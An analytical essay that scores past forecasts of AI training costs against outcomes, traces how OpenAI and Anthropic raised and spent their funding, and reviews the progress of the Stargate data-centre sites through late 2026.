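| US GDP | June 2026 |

Falling computing prices hardly change the date when the projected training cost would pass US GDP. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, that date would come five months later, in November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already. GPT-3 was good evidence for an early break, because it had used less than a fifth of the computation that the trend predicted for its release date.

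Lohn and Musser also considered limits other than money. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. The largest models also no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split each model across hundreds of chips that constantly exchanged results. Lohn and Musser thought managing this traffic was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

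Their argument up to this point was sound, but they went on to predict how AI research would change. They expected computation to keep growing more slowly, and wrote that future progress would probably depend "far more on a shift towards efficiency" in algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in computation. One of their examples was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which trained for only a few weeks on 16 TPUs, at a cost of perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. They advised the US government to attract and train talented researchers rather than simply outspend its rivals on computing.

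Lohn and Musser also suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI seemed to have shifted its attention from a bigger model to making money from products based on GPT-3, such as the programming tool Codex. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months after their paper. Training it took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the estimate used in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). That is about 240,000 petaflop/s-days, or 67 times as much as GPT-3.

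GPT-4 was still about 80 times smaller than the old trend would have required by then. The trend had broken, as Lohn and Musser said, but scaling continued. They had shown that growth of 11.5-fold a year was impossible to sustain, but that is not evidence against fivefold annual growth, which could continue for many years and still keep scale the main strategy.

Some of their advice is sound even without the forecast. They wanted researchers with small budgets to have access to large models because they feared that a few rich organisations would control the technology. Cottier and colleagues came to share that worry because training costs kept rising. The advice to train more researchers also made sense whether or not growth slowed. Their suggestion that computing power would matter less did depend on the forecast, and a government that acted on it would have bought too few chips.

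### What share of the economy did Apollo cost?

Carey and Lohn and Musser both treated Apollo as a guide to what a government might spend. It sounds like a fixed historical quantity, but writers on AI have given very different figures for it:

| Source | Apollo as a share of US GDP | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stine | 0.4% | Apollo's own budget in its peak year |
| Carey | 0.5% | The whole budget of the space agency NASA in 1966 |
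| Berg and Ho | 0.8% | The whole of NASA at the peak of Apollo |
| Lohn and Musser | 2.2% | Apollo's share of federal spending, given as a share of GDP |

The lowest figure for Apollo's share of GDP comes from a 2009 report for Congress by Stine, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. NASA received $4.5 billion in 1966, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. US GDP was $815 billion, so Apollo's share was just under 0.4 percent and NASA's about 0.55 percent. Berg and Ho's 0.8 percent must rest on different budget data. Lohn and Musser cite Stine for their 2.2 percent, but Stine gives that number as Apollo's share of federal outlays, not of GDP.

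At 0.4 percent of GDP, Lohn and Musser's Apollo benchmark would have been about $82 billion instead of $450 billion. A cost that doubles every 3.4 months would have passed the lower figure in February 2024, only eight months earlier than they calculated, so the mistake does not affect their conclusion. It would matter much more if the cost grew 2.4-fold a year, because the rise from $82 billion to $450 billion would then take almost two years.

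The Manhattan Project figure has a similar problem. Carey put the project's cost at 1 percent of annual GDP, but his source compares the total cost over three years with GDP in 1945. Stine puts the cost in the peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP, the same as for Apollo.

Even a correct figure would be a weak basis for a ceiling, because the government may have been willing to spend more on these projects than it did. No one agreed to the final cost of the atomic bomb in advance, either. Stine reports an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. A forecaster who treated the first estimate as the most the government would pay would have been wrong by a factor of about 15. In 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the work.

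Both projects also made things that only the government would use, so neither had to earn money. A company that trains an AI model hopes to sell access to it, so how much it will spend depends on what it expects to earn. OpenAI had made this point in 2018, writing that training runs could grow much larger "if sufficient economic incentive exists".

By 2025 the comparison served a different purpose. Berg and Ho used 0.4 percent of GDP, or $122 billion a year, and 0.8 percent, or $244 billion, to estimate how large a training run a national AI project could afford. They noted that American companies' purchases of AI chips were already heading toward the higher amount.

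### Cotra's $1 billion run and a tournament's $35 million

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated when AI might transform the economy. She did this by estimating how much computation such an AI would need and when somebody could afford it, so she had to forecast spending as well as chip prices.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's assumptions. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion, and eventually level off at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Her ceiling was the same share of GDP as Carey's, but she reached it by asking how much a company would pay for a project that might transform the economy, and what share of that would go to the final training run, rather than by extending OpenAI's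 trend. In August 2022 she lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025.

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in a tournament on catastrophic risks. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts in fields related to existential risk. Those who answered it forecast the cost of the computing used in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million.

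The tournament forecasters had two more years of evidence than Cotra, yet their medians were 17 to 29 times lower than her figure for a year later. Hadshar reports that many of them had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. At least one team cited Carey's calculation that nearly elevenfold growth in computation could last several years at most. That limit gives no reason to expect a run of only $35 million, which is less than a five-hundredth of his ceiling for a company. Cotra's forecast was also compatible with the limit.

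The superforecasters also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, which implies that the largest training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The forecast of slow spending growth contributed more to this delay than any other forecast tested.

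### What the runs cost

OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed. Its training run cost $40 million, already more than the superforecasters' median forecast for the most anyone would spend on a run by the end of 2024. OpenAI had probably spent much of that money while the tournament was still open, but it had not disclosed the spending.

As of December 2026, the largest known training run is the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost both from the price of renting chips for 246 million chip-hours, at about $2 an hour, and from the electricity plus the value the chips lost during the run. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because Epoch AI based it on vague public statements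 by xAI.

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, training costs rose about 12-fold in 28 months, or 2.9-fold a year. If the rise was steady, the largest run at the end of 2024 cost about $280 million, eight times the superforecasters' median forecast and almost five times the experts'. The superforecasters' figures imply a cost of $300 million in 2050, which Grok 4 passed 25 years early.

Compared with the public cost estimate for Grok 4, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high by about a factor of two. It may have been closer than that, because she was forecasting the most expensive run of any kind, which she expected to be unreleased and to cost two to eight times as much as the largest public run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on one run that year, according to Cottier and colleagues, but no public estimate confirms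 this. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which plots Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, still puts the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company like Anthropic could easily afford a larger secret run, since it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

These estimates leave out the experiments before the final run. Denain and Wu point out that they also leave out artificial training data and models that companies never release. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run. If the same range holds for Grok 4, computing for the whole project cost about $600 million to $2 billion.

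Brockman's forecast was the least accurate. Five more years of doubling every 3.4 months would have made the largest training run of mid-2023 about 200,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's. GPT-4's was only 130 times as large, so his forecast was too high by a factor of about 1,500. He knew far more than Carey about OpenAI's plans, but he should have seen from Carey's simple arithmetic that the money would run out around then.

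### Slower growth and cheaper computation

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the computation used in the largest language-model runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips have delivered 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. These figures are roughly consistent, since dividing the growth in computation by the gain in performance per dollar (5 ÷ 1.49) gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 2.4-fold growth is lower partly because it starts in 2016 and so includes the years when the largest runs hardly grew.

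At this pace, the cost of a run still rises much faster than the economy, but it started so low that it can take many years to reach a ceiling. According to Fortune (2024), Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, estimated in 2023 that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s. The formula gives a similar date. Cottier and colleagues found that hardware purchases for the largest runs were growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-4's $800 million, they would reach $30 trillion in about 11 and a half years, or late 2034. Lohn and Musser's trend line reached US GDP much earlier, in June 2026. Heim said that to spend even 1 percent of GDP on one run, "the capabilities need to be quite good", which left open the possibility that better models would justify higher spending.

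The price of computation also fell faster than Lohn and Musser expected. They thought $4.6 million was a realistic cost for GPT-3, or about $1,260 per petaflop/s-day. The equivalent figure for Grok 4 is about $85, a 15-fold fall in five years. Their main projection assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would double every four years. At that rate, the price would have fallen only 2.4-fold, and Grok 4 would have cost about $3 billion. The comparison is rough, because the two estimates use different chips and rental terms. But part of the difference in price comes from chips that do less precise arithmetic, a source of savings that Lohn and Musser thought was nearly used up.

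The difficulty of linking many chips did not stop training runs from growing either. Training Grok 4 took as many chip-hours as 28,000 chips would provide in a year, while the largest system Lohn and Musser described had 4,480 chips.

Carey had also looked at how much computation the trend would reach before it became unaffordable. One of his milestones was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, about 7 million petaflop/s-days by the median of the estimates he used. He thought the trend, if it continued, would reach that milestone in about three and a half years, when one training run would cost between $5 billion and $19 billion on his assumptions. Grok 4 came within a fifth of that amount of computation after seven years and cost about $490 million. Because developers took longer, they had better chips and never had to pay anything close to his ceiling.

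### Verdict on the two arguments

The cost-based argument correctly ruled out training compute doubling every 3.4 months for many more years. But that growth may already have ended when OpenAI described it in 2018, when runs cost a few million dollars. If so, it did not end because spending reached a ceiling based on the Apollo program or a company's research budget. Forecasters were wrong to conclude that spending would level off or that researchers would gain little from larger models. Those conclusions depended on what the next model would be worth to its developer, which the formula did not include.

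Forecasters in this period used the funding-based argument mainly to predict limits on AI spending. Many in the tournament took current spending as their guide and expected it to rise only a little. Cotra did better by asking what a successful model would be worth to the company paying for it. Extrapolating a measured trend also worked relatively well. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the tournament's early questions, it found that individual forecasters had not done better than this method. But extrapolation only helps if the trend is the right one, and Brockman extrapolated from six years in which researchers were catching up with budgets they already had.

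## How OpenAI and Anthropic raised their money

The 2022 forecasters who expected training costs to rise slowly were, in effect, predicting what investors would pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than they earned for years, so the size of each new model depended on whether investors would cover the difference. The first backers had little to judge except the founders and a trend in computing. Later investors could try a working model, and by 2026 they could see tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

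### A billion-dollar pledge and $130 million in cash

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and announced $1 billion in commitments from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other donors. Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to emails that OpenAI published in 2024. Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever the others did not give.

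OpenAI later said that donors gave about $130 million, or 13 percent of the sum announced, a far larger shortfall than the Human Brain Project's. Readers had some warning, because OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

OpenAI's donors had no model or revenue to assess, and they did not expect a return. By 2019 OpenAI's managers had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing they wanted. That March they created a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money but capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million stake could return no more than $1 billion.

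In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had recently built GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, but it had almost nothing to sell. Fear of a rival seems to have mattered more to Microsoft than what OpenAI had built or could sell. The month before, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had emailed his chief executive that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in AI. The email became public during the US government's antitrust case against Google. Congress had funded Strategic Computing for a similar reason, but Microsoft could also use OpenAI's models in its own products.

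### What a scaling law told investors

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and other OpenAI researchers published the evidence that later made larger models easier to justify. They trained language models of many sizes to predict the next word in a text and measured the error, which is high when a model gives the correct word a low probability. The error fell along a smooth curve as they used more computation:

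```
error = constant × computation^(−0.05)
```

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. If a small model has an error of 4.00, a model trained with ten times the computation should have an error of about 3.57, and one trained with 1,000 times as much should have an error of about 2.83. This regularity is called a scaling law. It holds only if the developer also increases the size of the model and the amount of training text in the right proportions.

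Before paying for a large training run, a developer can use the curve to predict its result from much cheaper runs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. GPT-4's run cost about $40 million, so at the same prices each smaller run would have cost no more than about $4,000.

In 1982, the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project could not use a small version of their machine to predict how well a large one would handle knowledge. With a scaling law, an AI developer can predict a large model's performance before spending most of the money, and finds out within months whether the prediction was right.

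But the curve predicts only a model's error, so an investor still had to guess whether a model with lower error would do something people would pay for. OpenAI conceded that some of GPT-4's abilities were hard to predict, even though its error was not. Similarly, the Fifth Generation's engineers met their target for inferences per second but found no users.

Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI also came before Kaplan's paper, so the published scaling law cannot explain it. Baidu researchers had reported similar curves in 2017, and OpenAI may have shown Microsoft early results, but the main public evidence in 2019 was that bigger models had kept getting better.

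### From a working model to revenue

Microsoft had much better evidence when it made its next large commitment. In September 2022 OpenAI showed Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates an early version of GPT-4 that answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced school biology exam. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which quickly attracted millions of users. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment, which press reports put at $10 billion.

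Later investors could also look at sales. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, it expected $3.7 billion in revenue and a loss of about $5 billion that year. It arranged another $40 billion in March 2025, and $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February 2026.

Anthropic went through the same stages faster. Former OpenAI employees, including Kaplan and Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021 and raised $124 million that May. They had no product, but they had helped discover the scaling laws and build GPT-3. In April 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million, including $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November amid fraud. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold the shares for about $1.3 billion. The investment was profitable, but it was weak evidence that FTX had vetted Anthropic carefully.

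Amazon and Google invested billions more after Anthropic released its first Claude models in 2023. From 2025 the company's revenue grew so fast that investors could compare its price with its sales:

| Date | Money raised | Value of Anthropic | Annualised revenue | Value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | About 37 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
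| November 2026 (public sale) | $81 billion | $1.75 trillion | $68 billion | 26 |

Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year. The last figure is four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter. Between September 2025 and November 2026 the company's value rose almost tenfold and its run rate about 13-fold, so investors paid less for each dollar of revenue than before. They still valued the company at 26 times its run rate, which makes sense only if they expected much more growth.

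Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong right up to the sale. Two days before trading began, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of the range. Anthropic eventually charged $83 a share and raised a third more than that estimate. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The previous IPO record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

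### Staged funding and the option to stop

Both laboratories received staged funding, in which each payment depends on the results of the previous stage. This can make a project worth backing when paying for everything at once would be foolish.

Suppose a laboratory wants to train three models costing $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Each has a 50 percent chance of working if the one before it worked, and only the third would earn money, bringing in $5 billion if it worked. The chance that all three work is one in eight, so the expected income is $625 million. An investor who commits to all three in advance pays $1.11 billion, for an expected loss of $485 million. With the same prices and odds, an investor who can stop after any failure always pays the first $10 million, but pays the $100 million only half of the time and the $1 billion only a quarter of the time. This lowers the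 expected cost to $310 million, for an expected gain of $315 million.

Investors in Anthropic and OpenAI have paid in stages or made part of their funding conditional. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion in September 2023 but paid only $1.25 billion at first. SoftBank could have cut OpenAI's $40 billion round of 2025 to $20 billion if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by the end of the year. Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.6 billion of a promised $13 billion by September 2025. A forecaster should therefore treat an announced sum as a maximum, with the actual amount depending on results.

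The Fifth Generation project had stages too, but they showed only whether engineers had met their milestones. OpenAI and Anthropic sold each model while they worked on the next, so their investors also learned whether anyone wanted the models.

The option to stop is worth less once a laboratory makes long commitments of its own. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and six times the $146.6 billion the company had available in cash, short-term investments and credit. Anthropic cannot get out of these contracts as easily as its shareholders can sell their shares, which they can do on any trading day.

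### What the money bought

Most of the spending went on computing. Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI, which started from a higher level, reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Brockman testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

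These sums are far larger than any estimate for a single training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6 percent of that went on the final runs of models it released, and the rest went on experiments and other research. Final runs took 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent if one family of video models is excluded.

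An investor who budgeted only for the final training run would have needed up to ten times as much money. It is also unclear how well such an investment would pay back. If most of the money buys knowledge of what works, a competitor can save much of the cost by learning it from published papers or from a model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of such savings in the spending data. Companies that copy should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

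Amodei and Altman disagreed publicly about how much computing to buy. In December 2025 Amodei said that some rivals were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and most listeners took this to mean OpenAI. Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI was presenting its larger supply as an advantage, and judged that Altman increasingly looked right. However, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares.

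The next few months gave each of them some support. In the third quarter Anthropic had to rent computing at short notice, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed the expensive computing, but the quarter also included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would still have made a profit. Its adjusted margin, which leaves out those charges and payments in stock, still fell from 19 to 15 percent. OpenAI had bought more computing in advance, and by December its revenue had stopped growing.

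### Scoring the revenue forecasts

Few forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn so much revenue so soon. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters expected the two companies to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario written to show unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

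Simple extrapolation did better, as it had for training costs. In an earlier projection, Epoch AI found that Anthropic had grown tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion in annualised revenue, and OpenAI 3.4-fold. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast, because such growth usually slows and both companies expected it to. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly near $45 billion by May, while *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August.

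Todd's title overstates how general the error was. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a different group forecast AI's results on technical tests, and the median forecast was close on most of them. The group expected AI to solve 40 percent of one set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2025, and it solved 40.7 percent. Todd's own revenue forecast will probably prove much too high rather than too low. His median for all frontier developers at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, while OpenAI's run rate in November and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue together come to about $118 billion a year.

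OpenAI's part of that total had stopped rising. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target, according to press reports summarised in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The reports attribute this partly to the poor reception of its latest model. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) adds that OpenAI had expected $70 billion or more by the end of the year. OpenAI also expected to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026, 80 percent more than planned, and had cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, of which it had raised about $11 billion by early November.

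OpenAI's losses are also much larger than Anthropic's. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic had lost in its whole history. OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* reports an earlier forecast that OpenAI would use up $85 billion in 2028.

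Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting decline, particularly since OpenAI's revenue had grown by about half in the previous quarter. The company also has time to recover. A source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at the 2026 rate of spending if all of it is available cash. The run rate is also an imprecise measure, because companies choose which period to extrapolate from, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its own.

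Anthropic's revenue growth slowed too, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. If that lower quarterly rate lasted, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Much of the laboratories' money came from companies that sell them chips and computing. In such a circular deal, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it on chips that cost the maker $3 billion to produce. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and owns a share of the laboratory, at a net cost of $3 billion. An outsider may then count the same $10 billion twice, as evidence of investors' confidence in the laboratory and of customers' demand for chips.

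In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Five months later Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $15 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Large technology companies also invested when Anthropic went public. Seven of them bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026).

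Unlike Lucent, which lent money to telephone start-ups in the 1990s, suppliers to the AI laboratories have mostly bought shares in them. The laboratories do not have to repay that money, so they cannot default on it. But if demand for AI falls, suppliers could lose sales at the same time as their shares lose value.

The best test is how much of a laboratory's spending its customers have covered, and Anthropic does well on it. In October 2026 it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Over the same period it took in at least $21 billion in revenue, judging by the yearly figures in a summary of the filing that ChatGPT wrote for Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*. Customers had therefore paid for roughly two-thirds or more of Anthropic's spending, although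 some of them were start-ups that relied on investors' money themselves. OpenAI does worse. Huxiu's figures imply that its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, less than its operating loss, so it still relies on investors for more than half of its costs.

### Verdict on the two arguments

Investors funded both laboratories, which built the models they had planned and sold them to millions of people. OpenAI has not reached its stated aim of building AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and it is still unclear whether the company will earn back the money invested in it. Anthropic's early investors have made very large gains at the current share price, but the company has yet to earn back what it has committed to spend.

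A cost-based argument would have been right about OpenAI in 2015. Donors were not going to give a charity billions of dollars for computing, as OpenAI's managers themselves concluded. The argument later failed because they found investors who expected a return.

The funding-based argument would have been badly wrong about the 2015 pledge, most of which never arrived. It did better after 2019, when investors could stop paying if a model disappointed them but mostly continued. It could not distinguish between the two companies in late 2026, when both had more than $100 billion available, even though Anthropic's customers covered nearly all of its costs and OpenAI's covered less than half.

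## Stargate and the data-centre build-out, 2023–2026

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so other companies have to pay for the buildings and chips first. In January 2025 OpenAI and three partners announced the Stargate Project, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. By late 2026 OpenAI had signed computing contracts worth more than that, but most of the sites were still under construction. Oracle was providing more of the hardware than SoftBank, the partner that was supposed to lead the financing. Over the same period the largest cloud companies raised their yearly capital spending to about five times its 2023 level, far more than analysts had expected.

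### A $500 billion intention

According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would start deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, would be responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The other initial investors were Oracle, a software and cloud company, and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi.

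Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and had his own AI company, replied that the main investors "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Sam Altman told him he was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, in Texas (Fortune, 2025), although seeing construction there could not have shown that anyone had $500 billion.

Musk seems to have been right that the money was not in place. In mid-2025 Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that Stargate had not yet been formed. The Decoder reports that the partners were still arguing over whether to use land controlled by SB Energy, a SoftBank affiliate, and had no binding agreement on what Oracle or MGX would do. OpenAI nevertheless signed a deal with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity and began to count two Texas projects as part of Stargate, although SoftBank had no role in them.

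From then on, Stargate was more a name for OpenAI's data-centre deals than a company. That makes it hard to judge whether the $500 billion target has been met, because OpenAI can count new deals towards it and leave out the ones that fail.

### Seven sites, one of them running

Builders measure AI data centres by the electric power they can use. One gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. At that price, $500 billion would pay for about 13 gigawatts.

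Satellite images, permits and company statements give a better picture of progress than the announcements do. The table combines the plans in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published that April, with later reports on two of the sites:

| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Expected completion | Latest known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Third quarter of 2026 | Partly operating in April 2026 |
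| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | End of 2028 | Construction well under way in October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | End of 2028 | Under construction in September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | End of 2028 | Steel frame and roofing on first building, March 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | End of 2028 | Foundations, February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | End of 2028 | Foundations, March 2026 |
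| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Unknown | Some land cleared, February 2026 |

Epoch AI first estimated Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, then lowered the estimate to 0.3 within a week. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 412 megawatts of computing equipment there, costing $15.6 billion. That is $38 billion per gigawatt, so Epoch AI probably calculated the cost from the capacity rather than taking it from financial accounts. If that cost is about right, the working part of Stargate in the spring of 2026 had cost around 3 percent of the planned $500 billion, nearly a third of the way through the four years. The partners had also spent money on unfinished sites, but they had clearly not put $100 billion to work "immediately".

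OpenAI instead measures progress by the capacity it has "secured", meaning signed for. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, reports that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, with more than 3 gigawatts added in 90 days. The article also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, which is better evidence that the project works.

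Oracle is due to own the hardware at five of the seven sites, which have about 8 of the 9.6 gigawatts in the table. SoftBank is due to own it at only two, Milam County and Lordstown. OpenAI had signed contracts for $730.4 billion of computing by November 2026, including about $300 billion from its Stargate deal with Oracle, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). These are face values that include optional amounts, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. Oracle announced in November that it had raised all the money it needed for the current phase of construction, including funds from its suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

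### Plans dropped, moved and added

In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* adds that winter weather had disrupted part of the cooling system. That article gives the cancelled expansion as 600 megawatts, while Epoch AI's figures imply 900. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". The original 1.2-gigawatt project and the 4.5-gigawatt agreement continued.

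According to O'Brien (2026), Microsoft took over the site OpenAI had declined three weeks after Bloomberg's report. Meta had also considered leasing it. Forecasters would have been wrong to treat the cancellation as a sign of falling demand, at least that spring, because another rich company wanted the same land and power.

OpenAI then signed a 20-year lease for a much larger campus in Pike County, Ohio, on the site of a former uranium plant. The campus will have about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, and construction should last until 2032. *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* (Nelson) cites a New York Times report that the campus could cost as much as $500 billion, the price of the whole original Stargate plan. But OpenAI will start paying only when completed capacity becomes available, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028 (OpenAI,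 2026). The rest depends on permits, power plants and financing that SB Energy, the owner, does not yet have.

OpenAI's forecast of its total spending has changed just as much. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026) traces planned spending on computing from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion in February 2026, then up to about $750 billion. Altman had said the first figure covered about eight years, so part of the fall comes from a shorter period. A July presentation put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion through 2030, although Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the July figure may include items that the February figure left out. OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion of cash over the same years, less than it had forecast in May, partly because its partners were financing much of the construction.

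Politics became a bigger obstacle in the autumn. Deutscher (2026) writes in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that in November voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI data centres, and Democrats won Congress after campaigning for curbs on construction. OpenAI was soon discussing whether to revise the capacity it expected for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The governor-elect of Texas had promised to pause all data-centre permits, but Thomas (2026) reports in the Cleanview newsletter that the Shackelford County site got its permit before she took office, and that she accepts she cannot stop projects that already have permits.

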